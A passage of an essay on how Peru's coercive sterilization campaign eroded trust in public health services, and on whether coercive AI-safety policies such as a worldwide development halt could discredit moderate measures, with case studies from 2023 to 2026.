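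| 1996 | −0.8 points | +0.02 | −0.03 |
| 2005 | −3.9 points | −0.07 | −0.15 |
| 2008 | −5.4 points | −0.08 | −0.06 |
| 2012 | −6.8 points | −0.15 | −0.06 |
| 2017 | −7.9 points | −0.23 | −0.09 |

None of the differences before 2000 is statistically significant, so the affected districts did not fall behind during the campaign, even though women there must have heard about bad experiences from neighbours. This supports the idea that the later publicity caused the damage.

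By 2017, when the study's survey data end, all three differences were significant, and the gaps in contraception and maternity care had roughly doubled or tripled since 2005. The effects may have lasted beyond 2017. The gaps may have grown rather than faded because repeated investigations brought the sterilizations back into the news. But they could also have grown because poorer, more indigenous districts were slowly falling behind for other reasons, and the extra controls suggest that this explains part of the increase.

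León-Ciliotta and colleagues think the effects lasted because people lost trust in the state itself, which remains when presidents change. In Latinobarómetro, an opinion survey, mistrust of the public administration rose more in districts with more victims. Mistrust of the government and the courts also rose, but those results are significant only at the 10% level. They find no clear change in mistrust of the president, Congress or political parties. These estimates are too imprecise to establish that people blamed institutions more than politicians, though the result for the public administration, which includes the health service, is fairly strong.

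### The disappointed supporters

People might react to a medical scandal because the victims were like them. León-Ciliotta and colleagues cite research on the Tuskegee experiment in the United States, in which doctors left black men with syphilis untreated. When the experiment became public, older black men living nearby lost the most trust in doctors.

In Peru this would mean a stronger reaction among Quechua speakers, rural women and women with little schooling, but the study finds no sign of one. In the simplest comparison, Quechua speakers and rural women in affected districts did not reduce their use of contraception or maternity care at all. But everyone in the survey was a woman of childbearing age, and so resembled the victims in one important way.

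How a district had voted did make a difference. The researchers divided districts by whether Fujimori's party had won more or less than the median vote share, 25.85%, in the 1998 local elections. The table again shows a district with 18 victims.

| | Weaker support for Fujimori | Stronger support for Fujimori |
|---|---|---|
| Contraceptive use | −0.7 points | −7.8 points |
| Pregnancy and delivery care | −0.03 | −0.22 |
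| Child health | −0.04 | −0.13 |

Nearly all of the decline took place where Fujimori had been popular. His party also lost votes after 2001 in places with more victims, about 4.5 percentage points in a place with the average number of victims. León-Ciliotta and colleagues conclude that his supporters felt let down when they learned what his government had done, and then trusted public services less.

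If they are right, many people whom a policy did not harm can still lose trust because of it. A government's opponents may already expect abuse, so learning of it changes their views little, while its supporters have more trust to lose. The Indian evidence is similar in one respect, since Pelras and Renk found that vaccination fell more outside the minorities whom officials are thought to have singled out.

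The evidence is weaker than the table suggests. When the researchers test language, residence, schooling, radio reception and political support together, political support still matters for maternity care, but it is borderline for child health and makes no difference for contraception. The votes are also district totals, so nobody knows whether the women who stopped going to the clinic supported Fujimori. A district where his party won 30% counts as a stronghold, although most of its voters chose someone else. Strongholds might also have lost government spending after he fell. The check on clinics and staff does not rule this out, because it does not separate strongholds from other districts.

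### How the register could mislead

The result also depends on which women registered as victims, about fifteen to twenty years after their operations. Registration was voluntary, and officials went first to five areas where they already knew of complaints, including Cusco, Piura and Huancavelica, before covering others. The register therefore partly reflects where officials looked and where women were willing to come forward.

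Uneven registration of victims could have made Fujimori's supporters look more disappointed than other people. Suppose two districts each had 100 victims, but only 10 registered in the district that favoured Fujimori, because women there did not want to accuse his government, while 40 registered in the other. If both districts lost the same amount of trust, the loss per registered victim would look four times as large in the pro-Fujimori district.

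León-Ciliotta and colleagues partly address this. Across districts, Fujimori's vote has almost no correlation with the number of registered victims or with the number of sterilized women in a separate health survey. If his supporters had been much less willing to register, his strongholds should have had fewer registered victims for the same number of operations. A large distortion is therefore unlikely, but the health survey counts all sterilizations, so it cannot show whether coercion was as common in his strongholds as elsewhere.

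The register's coverage of Quechua speakers is a bigger concern. They make up 48% of registered victims but only 8% of the women in the health survey whom public clinics sterilized during the campaign. Staff may have coerced Quechua speakers far more often, or officials may have searched harder for victims in Quechua-speaking areas. Quechua speakers may also have become warier of clinics after 2001 even in districts without registered victims. A comparison between districts would miss that, just as the Indian studies could have missed a nationwide withdrawal by minorities. These problems weaken the finding that people who resembled the victims did not react more strongly.

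In the 2022 version, the researchers repeated their main analysis using the survey's count of sterilizations instead of the register. The falls in contraception and maternity care were similar, so the overall decline does not depend on who registered. The effect on child health, however, was no longer significant.

### Sterilization and consent since 2000

Women turned away from sterilization after the campaign. Jimènez and Rendon report that its share of contraceptive use fell from 17% in the 2000 survey to 10% in 2016. Condoms and pills became more popular, while IUD use declined. The share of women using any modern method had risen from 10% in 1980 to 50% in 2000, but it reached only 55% by 2016.

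Jimènez and Rendon blame the sterilizations for this slowdown, but they also describe political changes that could have caused it. In the early 2000s Peru's government sought allies among conservatives who opposed family planning, and American policy on contraception also changed. National figures cannot show how much of the slowdown came from women's distrust and how much from the government's reduced interest in providing contraception.

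Between the mid-1990s and the 2010s, the share of newly sterilized women who were illiterate fell from 21% to 4%, and the share who lived in rural areas fell from 33% to 12%. These declines are consistent with staff no longer pressing poor villagers to have the operation, but they could also mean that village women who want it find it harder to get.

Consent has improved much less. Only 34% of women sterilized between 2010 and 2016 had received complete information, compared with 35% in the mid-1990s. More women in the later group had heard about other methods, but slightly fewer knew about side effects. As in India, ending a coercive campaign did not ensure that clinics explained the operation properly.

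### Child health while the campaign was running

Before the scandal, the programme may have helped some children. Battaglia and Pallarés compare provinces that mobile teams probably reached early with provinces they reached later. Contraceptive use was almost 10 percentage points higher in the early provinces, and mothers there breastfed for about three weeks longer. Childhood vaccination did not change significantly.

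The paper also estimates that the share of babies who died in their first year fell by 5 to 6 percentage points. The direction of this effect may be right, but it cannot be that large, because only about 4.6% of Peruvian babies died in their first year at the time.

The benefits differed between ethnic groups. Compared with indigenous mothers who used no contraception, those who used temporary methods breastfed longer, and their babies were 26 percentage points more likely to have the recommended vaccines at birth. Sterilized indigenous mothers showed much smaller gains. Battaglia and Pallarés do not claim that the type of contraception caused these differences, since the mothers who chose temporary methods may already have had closer ties to the health service.

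These findings are compatible with the later decline in child health. Free contraception and visiting medical teams could have helped families in 1996 and 1997, and the way the government ran the programme could have kept other families away from clinics after 2001.

### The sham vaccination drive in Pakistan

In 2011, while hunting for Osama bin Laden, the CIA used a sham vaccination drive in the Pakistani city of Abbottabad to try to obtain DNA from the people in his compound. The economists Monica Martinez-Bravo and Andreas Stegmann studied the effects of its disclosure. According to León-Ciliotta and colleagues' summary of the results, trust in vaccines and vaccination rates both fell, mainly in areas where Islamist groups had strong support.

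The pattern in Peru was nearly the reverse of Pakistan's. In Peru, the reaction was strongest among people who had probably liked the government responsible. In Pakistan, the people who reacted most lived where many already opposed the United States, and the Islamist groups they supported could use the story as proof that vaccinators could not be trusted.

The difference may be due to who deceived the public. The CIA had few supporters in Pakistan to disappoint, whereas Fujimori had millions in Peru. Together with Tuskegee, the two cases suggest that the group whose trust suffers most can vary from one scandal to another. They also show that a health service can lose patients over something it did not do, since most Pakistani vaccinators had no part in the CIA's plan.

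### Celia Ramos and the courts

Peru's courts have dealt with the sterilizations slowly. In 2003 the state accepted responsibility for the death of María Mamérita Mestanza, an indigenous woman who died of an infection after a sterilization that staff had pressured her into. But in 2009 prosecutors shelved 2,074 complaints on the grounds that too much time had passed. They later reopened the investigation, closed it, and reopened it again.

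Celia Ramos was a 34-year-old mother of three from a village in Piura. In June 1997 she went to the local health post for dental treatment. Nurses then came to her home several times to persuade her to be sterilized, and she signed a form on 1 July. Two days later a team operated on her in the health post, which lacked the equipment and medicines to handle an emergency. She had a severe allergic reaction and died on 22 July. In December, prosecutors closed her husband's complaint.

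The Inter-American Court of Human Rights ruled on Ramos's case on 25 November 2025, and the judgment became public in March 2026 (Global Justice Center, 2026). According to the Court's official summary, Peru had a state policy of mass sterilization, directed from the highest levels of government and carried out through coercion and threats. The judges held that Ramos's signature was not valid consent because staff had pressured her and had not properly explained the risks or alternatives. They ordered Peru to pursue those responsible, apologize publicly and write new rules on informed consent.

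On 22 October 2026 Peruvian prosecutors again closed the main investigation because of the time limit, even though they had concluded that the operations were systematic, took place without consent in 22 of Peru's 24 departments and amounted to a crime against humanity. Their file named 4,172 victims and 52 suspects, as Jara (2026) reports in *Nueva batalla jurídica para romper impunidad de esterilizaciones forzadas en Perú*. Fujimori had died in 2024.

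The victims' lawyers argue in CEJIL's *Más de 4.000 víctimas impugnarán decisión de Fiscalía de archivar investigación* (2026) that a time limit cannot excuse Peru from investigating such serious violations. They are challenging the prosecutors' closure of the investigation domestically and have asked the Inter-American Court, which monitors whether states obey its judgments, to examine it. Eljuri's *Cidh exige revertir el archivo del caso de esterilizaciones forzadas en Perú* (2026) reports that the Inter-American Commission also called on Peru on 4 December to reverse the closure.

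## The argument that coercion could discredit AI safety measures

Several commentators see a warning for artificial intelligence (AI) policy in the history of population control. Some researchers expect companies to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at every mental task, and fear that it could kill everyone. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped found the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence worldwide. Others want milder rules, such as safety tests before a company releases a new model. The commentators worry that coercive overreach, meaning force, threats or penalties beyond what the people affected accept as legitimate, would turn the public against the milder rules too.

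### The comparison with overpopulation

The comparison usually begins with Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist. According to Edgy Optimist's *False Prophets of Doom*, he predicted in his 1968 bestseller *The Population Bomb* that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s and 1980s. He also thought the United States should have helped India sterilize every man with three or more children, which he called "coercion in a good cause". The famines he predicted did not happen, and the world's population has grown from three and a half billion to more than eight billion.

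In 2023 Yudkowsky called for a shutdown of AI development in Time magazine. Pessimists Archive replied the same week with *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?* (2023), which calls Yudkowsky a false prophet like Ehrlich and argues that slowing AI would cause deaths by delaying new drugs. Pessimists Archive also says that the governments of India and China adopted Ehrlich's ideas, and that this led to forced sterilization and the one-child policy.

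That exaggerates Ehrlich's part. He endorsed compulsion, but India began its population programme in 1951 and gave the states sterilization targets in 1966, two years before his book came out. The Washington Examiner's *The dark legacy of Paul Ehrlich’s Population Bomb* makes a similar mistake when it traces the roots of India's programme to one of his chapters.

*The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 study, used computer models to explore how industrial society might collapse and presented them as illustrations. *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (Landau-Taylor, 2025) argues that enough of the study's followers took the models literally to carry out the Indian and Chinese campaigns. This fits China better than India, since scientists with computer models did help persuade Deng Xiaoping to limit couples to one child. Landau-Taylor accepts that the pattern does not show whether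 any particular prophecy is true.

In *The Doom Franchise*, Recht (2026) likens both books to current AI forecasts for a different reason. Recht argues that when experts present a policy choice as a calculation, people without the approved expertise lose their say in a decision that affects their lives.

Ehrlich died on 13 March 2026, and many commentators then condemned both his failed predictions and his support for coercion. Breakthrough Journal did so without mentioning AI. Nater (2026) defended him in *The response to Paul Ehrlich’s death reveals how growthism has brainwashed the world*, writing on behalf of Population Connection, a group Ehrlich had helped to found.

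Other critics are less concerned with whether the forecasts are right than with what believers might do. Dossier published *AI Doomers Built a Radical Ideology. Now Their Followers Are Acting* in 2026, after attacks on the home of Sam Altman, the head of the AI company OpenAI. It argues that someone who expects human extinction and judges actions by their consequences has "no logical ceiling on justified action". It acknowledges that campaign groups condemned the attacks, but complains that the groups have not explained what they would do if democratic politics proved too slow.

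### Failed forecasts and coercion

These critics often conflate the claim that a failed forecast discredits its cause with the claim that coercion does. In India, northern voters turned against Congress in March 1977 because they were angry about what officials had already done. Nobody could yet say that Ehrlich's forecast had failed, because he had predicted famines up to the end of the 1980s.

Ehrlich's failed forecasts did little harm to his standing among scientists. In Astral Codex Ten's *Galton, Ehrlich, Buck*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander lists the honours Ehrlich received after the Indian campaign, including the Crafoord Prize in 1990 and a fellowship of the Royal Society in 2012. In *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything*, Demsas (2026) complains that a leading scientific journal's tribute in November 2026 called him a visionary but left out his support for compulsory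 sterilization.

AI forecasts could also fail without any government having coerced anyone. In April 2025 Alexander and several co-authors published *AI 2027*, a scenario that in one version ends with AI killing almost everyone in 2030. The title gives the year they then thought most likely for the decisive advances, though their median estimates were somewhat later. *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), by the psychologist Steven Pinker, already points out how near 2027 is.

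Sceptics have made poor forecasts too. Alexander (2026) recalls in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that in 2022 Pinker doubted larger models would overcome simple errors in arithmetic and reasoning. An OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. This is good evidence against the view that AI would stay weak, but it does not show that capable AI will kill people.

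A forecast believed to have failed can damage moderate measures even when nobody has used force. In *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, James Lewis of CSIS, a Washington think tank, places AI in a series of mistaken panics that includes the population bomb. He dismisses the dozens of existing norms for responsible AI as unnecessary at best, and says turning them into law could stifle economies. He objects to exaggerated fear, so his objection would apply to those norms even if their supporters had never proposed a ban.

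The two problems could also reinforce each other. If governments halted AI development and no disaster followed, supporters would say the halt had worked, while critics would say there had never been any danger. Neither side could prove its claim, and people who had lost work or property to the halt would have a strong reason to believe the critics.

### From forecast to backlash

The argument about coercion is a chain with four links, each of which has a possible counterpart in AI policy.

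| Link | India | Possible counterpart in AI policy |
|---|---|---|
| A forecast of disaster justifies drastic action | Leaders thought population growth would keep India poor | Leaders fear extinction and impose a worldwide halt |
| The action harms people who did not consent | Poor men submit to surgery to keep their jobs or rations | Researchers lose their work and owners lose their computers |
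| Those people blame the cause | Voters turn against Congress and the sterilization drive | People blame "AI safety" as well as the officials enforcing the halt |
| The blame spreads to moderate measures | Some parents probably refuse vaccines | Companies and voters resist testing, incident reporting and licensing |

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written at MIRI, shows what the drastic action might be. The draft agreement would ban training a model with more than 10²⁴ calculations and require official approval and monitoring for training runs that use between 10²² and 10²⁴. At least two models that existed in 2025 had already used four or five times the upper limit. Governments would also restrict research into better training methods, since these could produce more capable models with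 the same number of calculations.

Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction justifies such limits, which might last for decades. They admit that the agreement would mean giving up useful technology and would create "some pathways for authoritarian risk", but they think the current race poses a greater risk of both extinction and concentrated power, their two main concerns. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, similarly holds that the harm from regulating AI too much is tiny compared with the harm from regulating it too little.

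Grace's comparison works if governments can choose a level of regulation and keep it. According to the discrediting argument, they may not be able to, because voters who consider the rules excessive might elect a government that abolishes even the modest ones. A supporter of safety rules could then have a reason to avoid overreach without thinking that extinction is unlikely.

A halt need not harm people without their consent. A public statement cited by Scher and colleagues, which tens of thousands of people signed in 2025, calls for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and there is "strong public buy-in". But the statement makes public support a condition for lifting the ban, not for imposing it. The draft agreement would initially put a council of the United States and China in charge, so most of the people affected could not vote for either government.

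Even in the historical cases, it is uncertain whether coercion led people to blame family planning itself. Indians blamed Congress and local officials for forced vasectomies, and many went on using contraception. AI safety might be easier to blame because the name covers many different aims. Landau-Taylor notes that people worried about extinction first called their work "AI safety", and that groups worried about misinformation and biased algorithms then adopted the term. Someone angry about a ban on large computers might not distinguish between these groups.

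Moderate measures may be blamed more for sharing staff and powers with coercive ones than for sharing a name. India's vaccination programme used some of the same health workers who had recruited people for sterilization, so parents had a practical reason to be suspicious. The table describes how three AI measures could be discredited in a similar way.

| Measure | What it involves | How overreach could taint it |
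|---|---|---|
| Model testing | Evaluators check whether a model can do dangerous things, such as help to make a weapon | Developers restrict access because a bad result could close their laboratory |
| Incident reporting | Developers tell a regulator when a model causes harm or escapes their control | Developers conceal incidents because a report could lead to prosecution |
| Licensing | Developers need permission to train or release a powerful model | Voters see every licence as a step towards a ban |

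These are possibilities that nobody has measured. Licensing looks the most likely to be discredited because a regulator could refuse licenses to everyone. Incident reporting needs cooperation from the people with the most to hide, so it would probably suffer if the agency collecting the reports also raided laboratories. Testing might survive better if independent evaluators with no power to punish ran it.

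Some critics already distinguish moderate measures from drastic ones. Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, dismisses most extinction scenarios as preposterous but accepts in the subtitle that "the dangers of AI are real". Lind (2026), in *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, opposes a comprehensive new system of AI regulation but wants governments to apply existing laws, amended where necessary, to dangerous uses. Pinker and Lind might therefore accept some safety measures even after rejecting a halt, whereas Lewis sees little use for even voluntary norms.

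Predictions that coercion will discredit a cause can also be wrong. Alexander quotes a Washington Post report from after the Emergency, which warned that forced sterilization had probably set back population control in India "by a generation", but the sterilization programme recovered within about five years.

### Who holds power and who would be bound

One reply is that Indian officials controlled police, salaries and ration cards, while most people who warn about AI can only try to persuade those in power. Calling for a halt does not coerce anyone. Scher and colleagues say that the political will for the agreement they propose does not yet exist.

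Ehrlich had no power over Indian villagers either, and the foreign consultants in India's health ministry did not send police to Uttawar. Advocates without power may also be unable to control how a government uses their ideas. Karan Singh's April 1976 policy stopped short of a national law compelling sterilization, but officials used force that year.

Landau-Taylor thinks AI campaigners would lose control in another way, because a government that came to believe in superintelligence would develop it for military use instead of stopping it. Landau-Taylor also points out that people from the movement already hold important posts in the American and British governments, so the reply about power applies less well to them than to protesters.

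Supporters of limits can also reply that the rules would restrict companies and computers, not people's bodies. This difference is important because a company could resume training if the government lifted a ban, while a sterilized man could seldom have children again. Grace thinks a society that stopped AI would be unlikely to go an extremely long time without restarting it.

The draft agreement would leave most private owners of computers alone. It would forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside monitored sites. The H100 is a specialized AI chip made by Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40% of that speed, 16 chips would take about 18 days to reach the threshold for official approval and five years to reach the outright ban:

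10²² ÷ (16 × 0.4 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 1.6 million seconds ≈ 18 days

A university group or a small company could therefore need approval for a few weeks' work, while someone with a gaming computer would be far below the limit. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares suggest a stricter rule in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to a review on Magzter, a digital newsstand, they would ban anyone from having more than eight of the most advanced chips without oversight and make AI research a crime.

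Research restrictions affect people more directly than limits on chips. Under the draft agreement, officials would use interviews and whistleblowers to find forbidden research. Police and intelligence agencies would look for hidden chips by monitoring electricity use, among other methods. Governments might also lower the limits on training, because better methods let developers build more capable models with the same number of operations. A threshold that affected only large companies at first could later reach students.

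Ordinary users would keep today's AI but might have to wait decades for anything much better. They could resent this, especially if they believed Pessimists Archive's claim that new models would find life-saving drugs. The loss would still be much less severe than forced surgery, and harder for any one person to identify, because a patient cannot know which drug a banned model would have discovered.

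AI companies are much better placed to fight back than the men sterilized in India were. They can hire lawyers, fund candidates and describe their losses as losses for the public. Less harm might therefore be enough to start a backlash against AI rules.

### Whether a treaty is ordinary law

In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky (2026) distinguishes lawful from unlawful force to answer the charge that his beliefs encourage violence. A good state tells people the rules in advance, so they can avoid punishment by obeying them and need not fear random attacks, even if some of the laws are unfair. On this view, a treaty that confined large collections of AI chips to supervised sites would be ordinary law backed by ordinary penalties. Yudkowsky has also said that, if diplomacy failed, states should be willing to destroy an illegal data centre with conventional weapons.

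He argues that private violence could not prevent extinction. If someone stopped one company, its researchers would join another and its rivals would buy the chips. Closing 5% of the industry would not save 5% of humanity, because the remaining companies could still build a superintelligence that killed everyone. Only a rule that applied everywhere could work. This answers Dossier on practical grounds, since someone who believes a disaster would be enormous still has no reason to commit a crime that would not prevent it. It does not persuade people who think a single attack might slow the race or frighten other developers.

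The call for law also has support outside the movement for a halt. In *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, Koh and Walton (2026) respond to technology executives' warnings by urging international lawyers to work on regulation. Those who support regulation don't necessarily support a halt, since international rules can be much milder than MIRI's draft.

A lawful policy can still discredit itself. Uttar Pradesh's published rules of 1976 made the penalty for missing a sterilization quota predictable, and employees could avoid it by finding someone else to be sterilized. Yudkowsky accepts that predictable laws can be terribly unjust. His distinction between a treaty and a firebomb does not show that people will accept the treaty.

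Some commenters on *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* objected that states can also use force unpredictably, for example when prosecutors choose whom to charge. Another commenter summarized a 2021 analysis of experiments in which people read about peaceful or violent protests. Peaceful protest raised support for the protesters' cause by a quarter of a standard deviation, while violent protest had no clear effect. This is weak evidence that extreme acts discredit a cause, and the experiments tested reactions to protesters rather than to governments enforcing a law, which a halt to AI development would involve.

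Alexander discusses legitimacy in a footnote to *Galton, Ehrlich, Buck*, a dialogue between invented characters. One of them, Coria, defends Ehrlich for taking his case to governments and letting them consider it democratically. Coria argues that in a crisis, legitimate governments may override rights that private citizens must respect. Alexander rejects this conclusion but finds it hard to say where the reasoning fails.

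India does not fit Coria's description, because the Emergency had shut down democratic debate before the campaign began. The comparison therefore does not rule out strict AI rules that an elected legislature passed after open debate and could repeal. It is a stronger argument against emergency powers, even if the emergency is real.

### Why environmentalism survived

The main part of Alexander's dialogue is about why forced sterilization helped to discredit eugenics, the movement to improve human heredity through selective breeding, but not environmentalism. He estimates that the United States sterilized 60,000 to 150,000 people in the name of eugenics. India's campaign, which Ehrlich had supported in advance in his book, sterilized millions. The character Beroe argues that if coercion is enough to condemn a movement, environmentalism should be far more discredited than eugenics.

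Adraste, who disagrees, says it is easy to separate compulsory sterilization from saving whales and cleaning up rivers. She also thinks environmentalism has had many other successes, and eugenics many other failures. Beroe replies that supporters of voluntary eugenics, such as sperm banks for talented donors, could make the same kind of distinction. Beroe thinks the real difference is that the crimes of eugenics became notorious, while some environmentalists' role in population control did not.

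This gives supporters of AI safety some reassurance. A broad movement can survive a terrible policy that one of its leaders recommended, and its harmless projects can keep their reputations if the public finds them useful and sees them as separate from that policy. If environmentalism is the right comparison, people could reject a worldwide halt and still want companies to test their models.

But India's government presented its campaign mainly as a cure for poverty, and Indian officials ran it. A man police took from Uttawar had little reason to blame American conservationists. Environmentalism may have escaped blame because few of the people harmed connected it with what had happened to them. Governments would impose an AI halt explicitly in the name of safety, so people harmed by it would be much more likely to connect the harm with AI safety.

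Eugenics is the less reassuring precedent. Francis Galton, who founded it in the nineteenth century, mostly advocated encouraging gifted people to have children. Others used his ideas to justify compulsory sterilization and, after his death, the murder of disabled people in Germany. University College London removed his name from a building in 2020. Eugenics is a much more extreme case than any proposed limit on AI because it involved mass murder and bad science, but the coercion also discredited voluntary measures and Galton, who had not called for it.

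According to Breakthrough Journal, the main population-control organizations have officially given up coercion, and the Sierra Club, the American conservation group that published Ehrlich's book, has closed its population programme. The club could do so without weakening its work on forests or clean water, which had never depended on limiting births. Some AI measures would be harder to separate, because a licensing system might use the same training thresholds and chip registers as a worldwide halt. People who distrusted the halt would then have a practical reason to distrust the licences.

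## How support for AI safety measures has fared after drastic acts, 2023 to 2026

No government has used force against millions of people for AI safety, as India did for family planning in 1976. The four episodes that come closest are much smaller, so they only weakly test the argument that overreach discredits moderate measures. A company board dismissed its chief executive, California's legislature passed a strict bill, someone threw a firebomb at the same executive's home, and a researcher's resignation set off a campaign against safety groups. Support for moderate rules could survive all four and still collapse after a worldwide halt that police enforced for years.

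### The OpenAI board

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and in 2023 its nonprofit board could still dismiss the chief executive. On 17 November four of the six directors removed Sam Altman, saying only that he had not been consistently candid with them. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him lost their seats.

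Many people assumed that the directors had fired Altman out of fear of AI. Two of them, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and supplied much of the early money for AI safety research. The investor Vinod Khosla blamed the movement for the dismissal. But Emmett Shear, who ran OpenAI for a few days before Altman returned, said the board had not removed him over any specific disagreement about safety. A law firm that reviewed the affair for the company concluded in March 2024 that trust between Altman and the board had broken down. Toner later said that Altman had misled directors for years, including about the company's safety procedures. In April 2026 Altman admitted that he had handled the conflict badly, according to The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026).

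Inside OpenAI, the people who wanted more caution lost influence. The two leaders of a team working on how to control superintelligent AI resigned in May 2024, and the company disbanded the team. One of them, Jan Leike, complained that safety had taken second place to new products, though this problem may have begun before Sam Altman's dismissal in November 2023.

The OpenAI board's dismissal of Sam Altman in November 2023 did not obviously set back government regulation of AI. Three weeks later, European negotiators agreed on the EU's AI Act, which included duties for developers of the largest models. Former board members Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley argued in 2024 that their experience showed why companies could not govern themselves and governments had to step in. The affair damaged the idea that a company's own board could restrain it, probably because the board had lost rather than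 because the public thought it had gone too far.

### California's two bills

In 2024 California state senator Scott Wiener proposed SB 1047, a bill covering AI models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans, be able to shut a model down completely and hire outside auditors. The state could have sued developers if a model caused mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage.

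OpenAI, Meta, Google and many investors opposed California's AI safety bill, SB 1047. Some opponents told start-up founders they could go to prison, because an early version treated false statements to the regulator as perjury. State Senator Scott Wiener, who introduced the bill, removed that penalty and a proposed new state agency. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out models by size, regardless of their use, and could give the public a false sense of security.

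Exactly a year later Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower bill by the same senator. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state, and it protects employees who raise concerns. The state can fine companies up to $1 million for a violation. The law does not require outside audits or a means of shutting a model down. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, had given SB 1047 only qualified support but endorsed SB 53.

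The defeat of the strict bill therefore did not prevent a moderate one. It may even have helped, since companies that had fought SB 1047 could see SB 53 as a tolerable alternative. But Newsom might have signed a bill like SB 53 in 2024 if Wiener had offered him one, in which case the stricter attempt delayed regulation in California by a year. It is impossible to tell from these two bills which explanation is right. SB 1047 also never took effect, so nobody could resent it for penalties they had suffered.

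### The attacks of April 2026

At about 3:40 a.m. on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Security staff put out the fire, and nobody was hurt. Police soon arrested a 20-year-old Texan at OpenAI's headquarters, which he had allegedly threatened to burn down. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* reports that, according to the federal complaint, he was carrying kerosene and a document about humanity's "impending extinction" and killing Altman. He pleaded not guilty to attempted murder. His lawyer said he had been suffering from acute psychosis, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

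Days later a passenger in a car appeared to fire a gun towards Altman's property. An Indianapolis councilman who had backed a data centre said someone had shot at his home 13 times and left a note reading "No data centers". Axios' *Sam Altman home attacks spark concern over AI-motivated violence* found no clear trend of AI-related violence, and the Indianapolis note, at least, was not about extinction.

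Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, told "doomers" to look at what they had "helped incite". Others replied that AI executives had also warned of catastrophe. Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, reported a similar disagreement between two researchers who follow the protest groups. Nirit Weiss-Blatt argued that talk of imminent extinction could radicalize anxious young people even without a call to violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism, warned against confusing people who want regulation or a pause with people who want to destroy technology by force.

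The suspect had only weak links to the organized movement. He had posted 34 messages over about two years on the public chat server of PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI. After he wrote in December that it was "time to actually act", a moderator warned him that calls for violence would get him banned. He had also asked on the forum of another group, Stop AI, whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and left when told it would. Both groups condemned the attack and said he had never been a member.

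Some safety groups had already been guarding against this kind of association. Holly Elmore, the head of PauseAI's American branch, had expelled Stop AI's founders because they wanted to break the law in their protests. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, had parted with its new director of public engagement, John Sherman, after recordings surfaced in which he said the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories. Sherman said he regretted the wording. These precautions probably made it harder to blame the groups for the firebombing, although Krishnan still tried to do so.

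Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes people inside the field condemning the attack while many social media users joked about it or praised it. These posts don't measure general opinion, but they suggest that the people most likely to cheer were angry at rich executives and had little interest in AI safety. Their approval is therefore almost no evidence of the cause's reputation.

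### The campaign of September 2026

In early September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". His posts had 173 million views by late September, and dozens of members of Congress called for action. Although nobody had used or proposed force, the hostile reaction was much better organized than the one in April.

Ough (2026) sets out the critics' case in *Welcome to the AI doom wars*. The researcher Parker Thayer noticed that accounts belonging to people who fear extinction had spread Coxon's posts within minutes, and he saw this as the start of a well-funded publicity operation to help Democrats regulate AI "into oblivion". He also pointed out that two of the main donors to AI safety work, Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, are investors in Anthropic. Elon Musk, who owns a rival AI company, called the affair a "psy op".

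The donors' investments are a fair reason for suspicion, but they do not show that the warnings are insincere. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without company ties, in which more than half put the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster at 10% or more. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was discussing the danger in 2013, eight years before he co-founded the company.

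In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) tried to find out who was promoting the attacks on safety groups. He used keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 tweets, identified dozens of accounts and sorted their posts into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult" or linking AI safety to the "woke left". All nine predated Coxon's resignation and spiked just after it. Many of the busiest accounts belonged to people or organizations tied to the industry or the government. They included the White House, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and Leading the Future, a campaign fund backed by AI executives and investors.

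This is good evidence that insiders amplified the campaign, but weaker evidence that they coordinated it, because accounts with similar opinions will post at the same time when news breaks. Johnston chose accounts that were already spreading the message, so his sample cannot show how many ordinary users agreed with them. He also found heavy posting by commentators with no known industry ties, including a few on the left who dismiss the fears as company hype. Johnston sympathizes with the safety groups, though he accepts that they are also well funded and deserve scrutiny.

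The campaign reached the top of government. President Trump called fears of AI taking over the world "a HOAX", and the White House shared a Pentagon post that rejected effective altruism. According to Johnston, critics were trying to make "AI should be regulated" sound like an extremist position. Under the discrediting argument, blame should spread this way after coercion, but here people with an interest in weak rules spread it after a resignation. This suggests that avoiding overreach would not protect safety groups from such attacks.

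### Polls, bills and the midterm elections

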